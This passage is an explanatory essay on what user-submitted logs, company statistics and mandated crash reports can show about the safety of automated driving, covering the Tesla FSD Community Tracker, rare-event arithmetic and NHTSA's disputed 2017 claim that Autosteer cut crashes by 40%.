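# User Reports, Company Statistics and Mandated Incident Reports as Evidence of AI Safety in Use

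## What is needed to judge safety from reports

Developers test AI systems before release, but some failures appear only after many people have used them. Evidence about safety in use comes from reports that users choose to make, statistics that companies choose to publish, and incident reports that companies must file by law. The record is longest for automated driving, where crashes happen in public view and can be compared with those of human drivers. Chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) now generate the same kinds of evidence, but mostly without that public visibility or a human record for comparison.

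People collect each kind of evidence for a purpose, and that purpose affects what they count. Tesla owners log when they take over from the car's driving software, largely to share experience with other owners. Waymo, which runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, publishes a running comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered over 270 million driverless miles with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than the human benchmark. A company publishes such a figure to persuade customers and regulators, though the figure can still be accurate. Regulators mandate reports to find defects. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Its stated aim is to give the agency timely notice of crashes that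 may point to a safety defect.

### Numerator, exposure and baseline

Showing that one system is safer than another requires a numerator, an exposure and a baseline. The numerator is the number of events, such as crashes or harmful replies, that meet a stated definition. The exposure, or denominator, is the amount of use in which those events could have happened, such as miles, conversations or hours of agent work. Dividing the numerator by the exposure gives a rate, which is compared with a baseline, such as the rate for human drivers on the same roads.

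In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated death, injury and crash rates for American drivers. In 2013 there were 32,719 road deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. There were also 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

Comparing death rates still requires choices about what to count. A 2016 article on the website Driverless Future objected that the numerator should be fatal crashes rather than deaths. The objection has some merit, because one crash can kill several people and the usual statistics assume independent events. The human baseline is even less certain. People do not report every crash, and Kalra and Paddock estimate that the full human figures may be nearer 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. If a company logs every minor crash while human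 drivers report about half of theirs, the company will look about twice as dangerous as it is. The death rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025. It also includes motorcycles, which have a death rate about 20 times the overall one, so excluding them would set a harder standard for a robotaxi.

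Reports often include no measure of exposure. Companies need not tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so readers cannot calculate crash rates from the agency's counts alone. The company with the most reported crashes may simply have the most cars on the road.

### Who is driving

SAE, the engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. In its chart (SAE, 2021), a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human constantly supervises, and a Level 4 system drives under limited conditions without requiring a human to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 despite its name, and Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. According to SAE's magazine (SAE, 2022), the person in the driver's seat of a Level 2 car is driving whenever the features are on, even with both feet off the pedals.

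A Level 2 crash record therefore measures the software and the supervising driver together. Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 10,000 miles, and drivers catch 99 of every 100 mistakes. The record will show one crash per million miles. If the maker then cuts mistakes to one every 20,000 miles, but drivers come to trust the car and catch only 97 of every 100, crashes will rise to one per 670,000 miles or so, even though the software has improved. Very alert drivers could also prevent every crash that bad software would cause. A crash count alone can't distinguish these cases or show what would happen without a driver in the car.

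### Whether a hazard exists and how common it is

People use the same reports to find out whether a hazard exists, which is called signal detection, and to estimate the rate at which it occurs. Evidence that settles one of these questions may be nearly useless for the other.

A single well-documented report can show that a product can cause a particular harm. Aronson and Hauben (2006) argued this for drug reactions in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, against the usual view that anecdotes are poor evidence. One of their examples is a urinary stone made of the drug the patient took, which shows without a clinical trial that the drug can form stones. The stone's composition has to be well documented, because a stone with only a little of the drug in it may have begun forming for other reasons. Even in the clearest cases, they write, researchers would still need independent data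 to quantify the risk, since one stone doesn't show how many patients will get one. For a car, the comparable evidence would be a record of what the software commanded in the seconds before an impact.

A regulator and a company can disagree about whether a system is safe without either being wrong. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the US after repeated incidents in construction zones. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California had called the cars an "imminent hazard", while the company pointed to its low crash rate. A few incidents of the same type are enough to show that the cars mishandle a particular situation. A low average over hundreds of millions of miles does not contradict that, because most of those miles were presumably nowhere near a construction zone. Waymo has also said that its benchmarks are for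 surface streets, so the comparison leaves out freeways.

### Four points of selection

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the cases people observe differ systematically from those they do not. It can enter at four points when the evidence is reports from use.

Comparisons can be biased by who uses the system. People who pay for driver assistance may own newer cars and drive differently from other motorists, and the first users of a new AI tool tend to be enthusiasts. The timing of use can also bias comparisons, since drivers may switch assistance on when the road is easy and off when it is not. Where a Level 4 fleet operates has the same effect. Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026), so a fair baseline has to come from similar roads.

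After that, somebody has to notice the event. Many cars automatically send data to their makers, which is called telemetry, but the amount varies a great deal. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports describes in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* how Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks late, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal crash investigators contacted the company. NHTSA warns that a maker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one without it simply because it learns of more of them. Its cars can then look less safe because they are better monitored.

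Finally, somebody has to report what they noticed. Under-reporting occurs when events that meet the definition are not recorded, and it is most harmful when it changes over time. In an invented example, a driver-assistance system makes 8 dangerous errors per million miles, and its maker never changes it. In the first year, most users are enthusiasts, and they report half of the errors. In the second year, the system reaches ordinary customers, who drive twice as far in total and report one error in five.

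| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 50 million | 100 million |
| Dangerous errors | 400 | 800 |
| Share reported | 50% | 20% |
| Reports | 200 | 160 |
| Reports per million miles | 4.0 | 1.6 |

Reports per mile fall by 60%, and the total number of reports also falls, while the number of dangerous errors doubles. A press release announcing the 60% drop would be accurate. The reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors reported, so a trend in it can be interpreted only if that share has held steady or someone has measured it, for example by fitting full recorders to a sample of cars and checking how many of the recorded errors their drivers reported. The trend can also be biased upward, when news of a bad crash prompts people to report errors they would once have ignored. Drug regulators have long used voluntary reports to detect signals of possible harm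 under these conditions, but those signals don't measure how often the harm occurs.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Even when the reports are complete and the exposure is known, chance limits what we can conclude from a small count. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the number of events in n miles follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = λn. The probability of exactly k events is then e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. Someone who observes x events in n miles estimates λ as x/n.

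The 95% interval around that estimate contains the values of μ that are compatible with the observed count, x. The lower limit is the mean at which x or more events would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the mean at which x or fewer would have that probability. Dividing both limits by n turns them into rates. James Hanley's table, *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, lists the limits. For 3 crashes in 10 million miles, they are 0.62 and 8.77, so the count is compatible with any true rate between those values per 10 million miles, and the upper limit is about 14 times the lower. For 30 crashes, the limits are 20.24 and 42.83, and the upper is about twice the lower.

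If no events occur in n units of exposure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If an event has probability p on each occasion, the probability of n occasions without it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest value still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which is very close to 3/n when n is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were advertising complication-free operations. In its examples, published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

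Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death before the upper bound on its death rate fell to the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The exact formula, n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109), gives about 275 million miles, and dividing 3 by the human rate gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 2025 death rate gives nearly the same result, about 272 million miles.

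A fleet that drove 275 million miles without a death would rule out, at 95% confidence, a death rate above the human one, but would not show how much safer it was. A death along the way would not show that the fleet was worse than human drivers, who would average three deaths over the same distance. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths and have only about a 22% chance of finishing with none. By Hanley's table, the distance needed to rule out a rate above the human one rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

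Kalra and Paddock also asked harder questions, and for less severe events:

| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, to show a rate no higher than the human one (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

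With 80% power, a fleet that really is 20% safer would pass the test four times in five. When Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo has now driven 270 million miles, which makes a comparison of injuries feasible, but the evidence on deaths remains thin.

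*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected to RAND's larger figures for deaths because they rely on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. The inaccuracy matters little for a 20% improvement, because 11 billion miles would bring about a hundred deaths, but it matters a great deal for large improvements. For a fleet 90% safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles, which cannot be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The objection does not apply to the zero-death figure, which was calculated without the approximation.

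A different complaint is that the calculation assumes nothing is known about the car beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on an engineering mailing list, a reliability researcher argued in 2025 that nobody develops a vehicle without extensive precautions, and that the sensible question is how much the driving adds to the confidence one already had. Prior knowledge can change the answer a great deal. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) considered a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. Starting instead from the older agent's known risk of 0.15%, and a judgement that the new one was unlikely to be more than five times as risky, they got an upper bound of 0.11%. The second figure is only as good as that judgement, and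 a company and its regulator may disagree about it. The rule of three at least lets an outsider see what the record supports by itself.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating the upper bound as an estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gave her a roughly 2% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of the rate gave about 5%, so the supposedly cautious figure had made the danger look smaller.

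This arithmetic assumes a constant rate, but companies keep changing their software. Miles driven by an old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. A narrow confidence interval also doesn't correct for selective reporting. In the invented example above, the second year's 160 reports give a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 1.9 errors per million miles, but the true rate is 8.

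## Tesla owners' log of Full Self-Driving disengagements

The FSD Community Tracker is a public website where Tesla owners log their drives with Full Self-Driving, including each time they took over from it. Elias Martinez, one of the software's earliest testers, hosts the site and developed it with help from a Canadian Tesla driver. In *'Elon is gambling'*, Hetzner (2025) reports that drivers enter problems on the car's built-in screen as they arise, and the car stores the entries until they can upload them. The site recognises its top contributors every week, which gives people a reason to log a lot of driving.

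The FSD Community Tracker defines a disengagement as a takeover by steering, braking or pressing the accelerator because the car required it. A disengagement is critical if the driver was avoiding an accident or the car was doing something unsafe, such as running a red light or stop sign or driving on the wrong side of the road. Takeovers for problems such as a wrong lane or a clumsy merge are non-critical. A light tap on the accelerator or a touch of the turn signal doesn't count as a disengagement.

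The site's best-known figure is miles per critical disengagement, so higher is better. The miles are those that volunteers chose to log, and the number of critical disengagements depends on the judgement of the person in the driver's seat. The figure has no human baseline, because human drivers have nobody to take over from them.

The log covers a small share of the miles driven with FSD. In August 2024 it held 150,000 miles, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Tesla claimed 1.6 billion miles of FSD driving at the time, so volunteers had logged about one mile in every 10,000. By 2025 the log had grown to hundreds of thousands of miles. The site's menus list only the 100 testers with the most data, but a 2026 analysis on Dominik Roth's blog found records for 387 in the database behind the charts. The figures by version below come from that analysis. The last two columns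 leave out testers with fewer than 50 miles.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement, all roads | City only | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 121 | 7.8% | 43.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 6.8% | 26.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

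### How Musk, enthusiasts and critics have cited the log

In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, cited the log as proof of progress, sharing a chart in which highway miles per critical disengagement rose from 85 on version 12.5 to 724 on version 13.2. He wrote, "This is what exponential improvement looks like." Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, pointed out that Tesla had replaced its older highway software partway through version 12.5, so the 85 averaged two different systems. Electrek's *Elon Musk misrepresents data that shows Tesla is still years away* separated them and found that the later 12.5 releases already averaged 393 highway miles per critical disengagement, which makes the improvement to version 13.2 less than twofold.

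The highway figure of 724 miles per critical disengagement was also based on very few events. Volunteers had logged only about 8,000 miles on version 13, so there could have been at most 11 critical disengagements, even if all those miles were on highways. A month later, with nearly twice the data, the highway figure had dropped to 624 miles, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled*. The figure for all roads hardly changed, from 493 miles to 489.

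Enthusiasts have made the same mistake with even less data. When version 12.5 first appeared, in August 2024, some Tesla fans celebrated a figure of 331 miles between critical disengagements. Electrek noted that it came from 1,591 logged miles, which implies about five critical disengagements. The Poisson limits for five events in that distance are about 136 and 980 miles per disengagement, and the average for version 12.5 later came out at 183. Fans have also dismissed the log as flawed when its figures were unflattering. One Electrek reader suspected that the log favors the software, because the people supplying the data are enthusiasts who want it to succeed.

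The financial analyst Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research used the log in 2026 to argue that FSD was getting worse. *Tesla's FSD safety metrics sharply deteriorating, says analyst* gives his figures as 4,109 city miles per critical disengagement on version 14.1 and 809 after version 14.2 came out. Johnson compared the 809 with the 30,000 city miles that he said Waymo reached before it took safety drivers out of its cars. Other writers have given quite different figures for Waymo, with Hetzner citing 17,311 miles for 2023 and Electrek once citing 95,000. Waymo's figures also come from its own test operation, which has its own rules about when to take over, so we can't learn much about how far apart the systems are by dividing one number by the other.

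Martinez is a critic of Tesla. He told Hetzner that the software had "come a long way" but still ran red lights and drove on the wrong side of the road too often for Tesla to have launched its robotaxi service in Austin.

### The rise and fall of version 14

The drop that alarmed Johnson came right after an even larger rise. Miles per critical disengagement rose from 444 on version 13.2 to 9,263 on version 14.1, then fell to 1,642 on version 14.2. Version 14.1 went mainly to early-access users, while version 14.2 came with a 30-day free trial for about 1.5 million vehicles, every car in North America with Tesla's newer computer.

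Roth mistakenly describes the peak as 9,300 city miles. The code for his charts labels 9,263 as total miles and gives 4,109 for city driving, the same number Johnson quoted. Because neither man had any other record of how the cars drove, this agreement shows only that both copied the dashboard correctly.

Roth considers three explanations for the fall: inexperienced trial users disengaged more readily, the software got worse, or the peak came from too little data. He accepts the third and rejects the other two, apart from one bad release later on. His reasoning about each explanation is weaker than it looks.

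He tested whether inexperienced users were the explanation by applying the site's filter that excludes anyone with fewer than 50 logged miles. The share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by no more than half a percentage point on any version, and he declared the explanation falsified. But 50 miles is only an hour or two of driving, which somebody on a free trial could pass in the first week, so the filter barely separates new users from experienced ones.

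Half a percentage point is also a large change when the rate being measured is only about half a point. Leaving out the low-mileage testers cuts the share of version 14.1 drives with a critical disengagement from 0.6% to 0.2%, but the share on version 14.2 is 1.1% with or without them. The rate therefore less than doubled between the two versions if everyone is included, but rose more than fivefold if the low-mileage testers are left out. A good part of the collapse depends on whose drives are counted, a possibility Roth thought he had ruled out. The same fivefold increase appears as a fall in clean drives from 99.8% to 98.9%, which is why the percentage of clean drives "barely moves" across version 14, as Roth remarks.

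To test whether the software got worse, Roth compared results for the 17 people who had usable data on both version 13 and version 14. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points with version 14, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. This comparison can't explain the fall from 14.1 to 14.2, because it lumps all of version 14 together.

The 17 testers are also selected on the outcome. The database gives no rate for a tester who had no critical disengagements on a version, so the group includes only people who had at least one on each version. It leaves out anyone who went from three on version 13 to none on version 14, or from none to three, and these are the people whose experience changed most. Roth acknowledges that the group is small and unrepresentative. He suggests that it under-represents testers whose results improved, which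 may be right but can't be established from the data he presents.

Roth also emphasizes that 76% of the testers' records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement. He reads this as a sign that the software is so reliable that the measure is becoming hard to compute. But the percentage depends on how far each tester drove. At Roth's overall figure for version 14, one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles, 76% of testers would have a clean record if each had logged about 535 miles. With shorter records, much worse software would produce the same percentage. The percentage also depends on counting blank entries as clean records, which is plausible but is Roth's own inference from how the database encodes answers.

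The remaining explanation, which Roth accepts, is that the peak was a fluke of sparse early data. He says a very wide confidence interval on version 14.1 confirms this, but the interval in his chart code is narrow, from 9,138 to 9,388 miles. That interval can't be a real measure of the uncertainty, because estimating the rate that precisely would have required volunteers to record around 21,000 critical disengagements over nearly 200 million miles, far more than the whole log contains.

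Roth doesn't report how many critical disengagements the peak figure is based on. If there was just one in 9,263 miles, the Poisson limits allow a true figure as low as about 1,660, and the fall to 1,642 could be almost entirely luck. An earlier snapshot makes a single event hard to accept. In October 2025, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* put version 14 at 732 miles per critical disengagement after a little over 4,000 miles, which implies about six events. Testers would have had to log more than 50,000 further miles on version 14.1 without a critical disengagement to raise that average to 9,263. If they did, the peak would rest on a lot of driving, and chance would not explain the fall. Alternatively, some of the early events may have later dropped out of the figure, perhaps because of the 50-mile filter or because somebody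 corrected the entries. In that case, the peak was never a good summary of what drivers had experienced.

The cause of the fall is still unknown, and determining it would require the raw counts. The comparison with version 13 is more reliable. The figures for versions 14.2 and 14.3 are both about four times the figure for version 13.2. Roth puts the gain at five to eight times, which is more than his own table supports.

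### Why a disengagement is not a crash avoided

The tracker's definition of a critical disengagement covers much more than crashes that the driver prevented. EMEA Tribune's *Musk Says Unsupervised Full Self-Driving Is Almost Here* treats the two as the same, telling readers that without the driver the system "will crash". A car that starts to roll through a red light at an empty junction has done something unsafe, and the driver is right to stop it, but in most such cases nothing would have hit it. In other cases the car might have corrected itself a second later, or another driver might have braked. Once the driver takes over, nobody finds out what would have happened. Someone with the car's sensor recordings could simulate it, but the volunteers have only their own impression.

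Critics can misread the log too. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads FSD at Tesla, has said that unsupervised driving would require as many miles between critical interventions as humans drive between collisions, or about 700,000. Electrek has repeatedly divided that number by the log's miles between critical disengagements and concluded that FSD had to become more than a thousand times better. That follows from Elluswamy's standard, but it compares takeovers with collisions. If only one critical disengagement in 50 would have ended in a collision, the gap in collision rates is 50 times smaller. Roth estimates that there are about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash, by comparing the volunteers' rate with Tesla's crash figures. But those crashes happened with a driver supervising, so the ratio doesn't measure how many would have happened without one.

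The count also depends on how cautious the driver is. Suppose two people each drive 10,000 miles with identical software, and each car does something questionable 20 times. One driver takes over every time and logs 20 critical disengagements, or one every 500 miles. The other waits to see what the car will do and takes over only 4 times, logging one every 2,500 miles. The second driver's record looks five times better, even though waiting put that driver in more danger.

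The log contains much larger differences than this. In Roth's breakdown by state, testers recorded a critical disengagement every 80 miles in Oregon and every 2,524 miles in Texas, while testers in Nevada logged 21,363 miles without one. Roads and weather must account for part of the gap, but a state's figure may come from only a few people, so one nervous or relaxed driver could change it substantially.

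Drivers may also become less cautious as the software improves. Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, has tested every version of FSD, and in *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent* he admitted that his attention had begun to slip. A driver who goes 2,000 miles without needing to take over has watched the car drive for 30 to 40 hours. Inattentive drivers will miss some of the car's errors, and unnoticed errors don't enter the log. Part of the rise in miles per disengagement could therefore come from inattention rather than better software, and the log doesn't show how much.

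Tesla now gives drivers a further reason to delay or avoid taking over, since a driver 9,000 miles into a streak without interventions would lose it. *Tesla FSD Streaks Feature Gamifies Self-Driving Software* (Feder, 2026) covered a feature in April that turns uninterrupted use into a game. In May, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*, the company began showing on the car's screen the miles driven since the last intervention.

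The log is also limited to the roads and days on which drivers trusted FSD. Many leave it off in bad weather or other difficult conditions, as Electrek's *Is Elon Musk delusional or lying about Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’?* (2025) pointed out.

### A drive across the country without intervention

Tesla and its fans often point to long drives that a car completed by itself. The best documented is by David Moss, who sells lidar (laser-based distance sensors that Tesla's cars don't use) in Washington state. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) reports that he traveled over 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina in 2 days and 20 hours with no interventions. ClubAlfa's *20,000 miles, zero human touches* puts the distance at 2,732 miles and attributes the record to the FSD Database, a separate community tracker that logs mileage to a tenth of a mile. Omar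 Qazi, a well-known Tesla promoter, built the FSD Database.

By the rule of three, 2,732 miles without an intervention give a 95% upper bound on the intervention rate of about one every 910 miles. Someone who took the drive at face value could rule out software that needs an intervention every 500 miles, but not software that needs one every 1,000. Showing by the same method that a car meets Elluswamy's standard of 700,000 miles would take 2.1 million miles without an intervention, or nearly 770 such trips in a row.

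Even the bound of 910 miles is generous, because the rule assumes that someone chose the stretch of driving before knowing how it would turn out. Tesla publicised this trip because it succeeded, and would not have published a customer story about a failed attempt. At the log's rate for version 14.2, one critical disengagement every 1,642 miles, about 19% of drives this long would have none, so with more than a million people using FSD, someone was bound to complete one.

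Moss has since gone much further, and luck explains this less well. The trip was part of a 12,961-mile run that ended in January 2026, when he took over in snow in rural Wisconsin. At the log's rate, only about one driver in 2,700 would get that far without a critical disengagement. He then started again, and *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reported a streak of 20,000 miles. Two runs of this length by the same person suggest that his driving differs in some way from the average tester's.

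Moss drove 2,732 miles without any interventions, even minor ones. In the log, testers using version 14.2 disengaged on about one drive in six. The figures imply an average drive of around 18 miles, so they took over roughly once every 110 miles. At that rate, the chance of covering Moss's distance without a takeover is practically zero. Long stretches of motorway and a good car would have helped, but Moss presumably also tolerated wrong lanes and awkward merges that other drivers would have corrected. His record is good evidence of how far one driver could go without touching the controls, but much weaker evidence of how often a typical driver should take over.

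Short videos of flawless drives show even less. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* observed that even Tesla's harshest critics accept that the car can complete such trips. They dispute how often it fails over millions of miles, which a video of a successful drive doesn't show.

### The case for keeping the log

For most of the log's history, there was no competing figure. Tesla announced in 2024 that new versions would go several times further between necessary interventions, but it gave no starting figure, so outsiders could not work out the distance in miles. This may have changed recently. BASENOR's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), an article by a seller of Tesla accessories, reports that in August 2026 Tesla claimed over 25,000 miles between driver interventions. That is about 14 times the log's figure for version 14.3, although the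 log counts only critical takeovers and Tesla's phrase sounds broader. Without a published definition from Tesla, nobody can say whether the two figures conflict. The log's definitions are imperfect but public, and anyone can download its data to check a claim, as Roth did.

The long-run trend is also too large to dismiss as an artefact. Critical disengagements occurred in 38% of logged drives in February 2022 and in fewer than 2% in May 2026. For reporting habits alone to explain this, today's drivers would have to overlook or tolerate about 19 of every 20 events that drivers in 2022 would have logged. Complacency and streak-chasing might account for a factor of two or three, but it is hard to see how they could account for a factor of twenty. FSD has almost certainly improved a great deal, though the log can't show exactly how much.

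The log can also help identify a bad release early. In 2024 Tesla promised that version 12.5.2 would go about three times further between necessary interventions. After some 2,500 logged miles, Electrek found a critical disengagement every 35 miles, compared with every 174 miles for the releases just before it. That is about 70 events, when the older rate would have produced 14. If the events are independent, chance can't explain the gap, but a few unlucky or demanding drivers could, because 2,500 miles is not much driving to share among them. In 2025, version 13.2.9 averaged 342 miles over 40,000 logged miles, while the other 13.2 releases had averaged more than 500 over a similar distance. Electrek noted that Tesla's own safety report also showed a decline that year, though most of the log's signals have no such outside support.

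Some increases in logged disengagements will be false alarms. The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose from 5.1% in June 2025 to 11.4% in August, then fell back to 5.0% by September. Tesla shipped no major new version in those months, so a change in who was logging, or where they were driving, seems a more likely cause than the software getting worse and then recovering.

The results for version 14.3 are harder to interpret. The share of drives with any disengagement doubled, from 17% to 35%, while critical disengagements stayed at about one drive in a hundred. Roth traces the increase to version 14.3.2, for which Tesla had rewritten part of the underlying software. Owners complained at the time that their cars braked for no reason and missed turns. The same release began asking drivers to give a reason for each disengagement. That may have led some of them to log takeovers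 they would previously have left out, but it wouldn't make a car brake for no reason. An engineer at Tesla could find the drives behind those complaints in the company's own recordings and see what the software did. It would matter little for this purpose whether the true share was 35% or 25%.

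## The 2017 claim that Autosteer cut crashes by 40%

Tesla owners keep their own log because outsiders can't see the company's records. NHTSA obtained some of those records in 2016 while investigating a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Model S drove into a truck crossing the highway. Autopilot was on, and neither the car's automatic emergency brakes nor the driver reacted. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, less capable than FSD, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in the middle of its lane.

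NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), includes one paragraph and a chart on crash rates. Investigators used Tesla's data on cars with Autopilot to compare how often airbags deployed in crashes before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. The rate fell by "almost 40 percent", from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles. In footnotes, NHTSA added that only about a third of the cars had any miles before installation, and that the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. It did not publish the number of crashes or miles behind the chart.

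Elon Musk posted the 40% sentence on Twitter the same day (Fortune, 2017), and the press took it as a verdict on the whole system, as in Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes* (2017). In March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. In a public statement, reprinted in full in Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot was activated during fatal crash under investigation*, Tesla claimed that the US government had found Autopilot "to reduce crash rates by as much as 40%". NHTSA had only compared crashes in which airbags deployed before and after Autosteer was installed, but Tesla extended the result to crashes in general and credited Autopilot.

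The law professor Bryant Walker Smith explained in *Tesla's Fatal Crash* (2018), before anyone outside had the data, why this claim was hard to believe. If drivers used Autopilot for half their miles, it would have to prevent 80% of crashes while it was on to cut the total by 40%. In Pennsylvania's records, about 20% of the vehicles in reported crashes had been struck from behind. Autopilot could rarely prevent those crashes, so it would have had to prevent practically all the others. Smith also noted that Tesla had added automatic emergency braking about half a year before Autopilot. Some of the "before" miles were therefore driven without a feature that, according to research NHTSA cited in the same closing report, cuts rear-end crashes by 40%.

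### What the data contained

Randy Whitfield, a statistician at the small Maryland firm Quality Control Systems, requested the data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in June. NHTSA refused the request in July because it expected disclosure to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". A federal judge was not persuaded, and the government released the data in November 2018, 677 days after NHTSA published the claim. Whitfield has worked for lawyers who sue carmakers and others, but he told Wolfe that no client had paid for the case (*Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits*, 2019).

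Quality Control Systems Corp. published Whitfield's analysis as *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the next one after it. Matching readings give the mileage at installation, but only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had matching readings and an otherwise complete mileage record.

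In those cars the crash rate rose by 59%. Subtracting them from NHTSA's totals shows that the whole improvement came from cars with incomplete or uncertain records:

| | Complete records | All other cars | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 5,714 | 38,067 | 43,781 |
| Airbag crashes before Autosteer | 32 | 54 | 86 |
| Miles counted before | 42.0 million | 22.8 million | 64.8 million |
| Crashes per million miles before | 0.76 | 2.37 | 1.33 |
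| Airbag crashes after Autosteer | 64 | 128 | 192 |
| Miles counted after | 52.8 million | 183.0 million | 235.9 million |
| Crashes per million miles after | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The rate of 2.37 should have raised suspicion. It is three times the rate for cars of the same models with complete records, and more than twice Smith's rough estimate of about one airbag crash per million miles for ordinary cars in Pennsylvania.

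The rate is so high because NHTSA counted crashes without counting the matching miles. For 14,260 cars, Tesla gave a mileage reading after Autosteer was installed but none before, and NHTSA counted 15 crashes before installation but no miles. Another 14,791 cars had neither reading. NHTSA treated them as having left the factory with Autosteer, although three of their crashes were listed as happening before installation. Another 8,881 cars had different readings before and after installation, and NHTSA ignored the miles in between. Those miles came to about 59 million, 2.6 times the miles before installation that NHTSA counted for the same cars.

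### How missing miles create an improvement

A hypothetical example shows how this produces a false result. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before a software update and 20,000 miles after it. The update has no effect on safety, so the fleet averages one crash per million miles both before and after. For 400 of the cars, nobody recorded the earlier mileage. An analyst enters it as zero but still counts those cars' four earlier crashes.

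| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 10 | 20 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 20 million |
| True crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Miles recorded | 6 million | 20 million |
| Calculated crashes per million miles | 1.67 | 1.0 |

The analyst would report that the update cut crashes by 40%. Leaving out the 400 cars would give the correct rate before the update, six crashes in 6 million miles, because those cars crash as often as the others. If their drivers had been worse, leaving them out would introduce a different error.

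The same correction removes most of the improvement in NHTSA's data. If we keep only the cars with complete records and the 8,881 with mismatched readings, the crash rate falls from 1.05 to 0.94, a drop of 11% instead of 39%. That calculation still leaves out the 59 million miles that NHTSA ignored. If we split those miles evenly between the two periods, the rate rises by about 4%. If we assign them all to the later period, it falls by about 40%, and if we assign them all to the earlier one, it rises by about 70%.

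Quality Control Systems found that the miles NHTSA ignored were concentrated in cars with very few recorded miles before Autosteer installation. This suggests that NHTSA missed a larger share of the miles driven before installation than of those driven after, though it doesn't show how the ignored miles should be divided between the two periods.

### How NHTSA and Tesla responded

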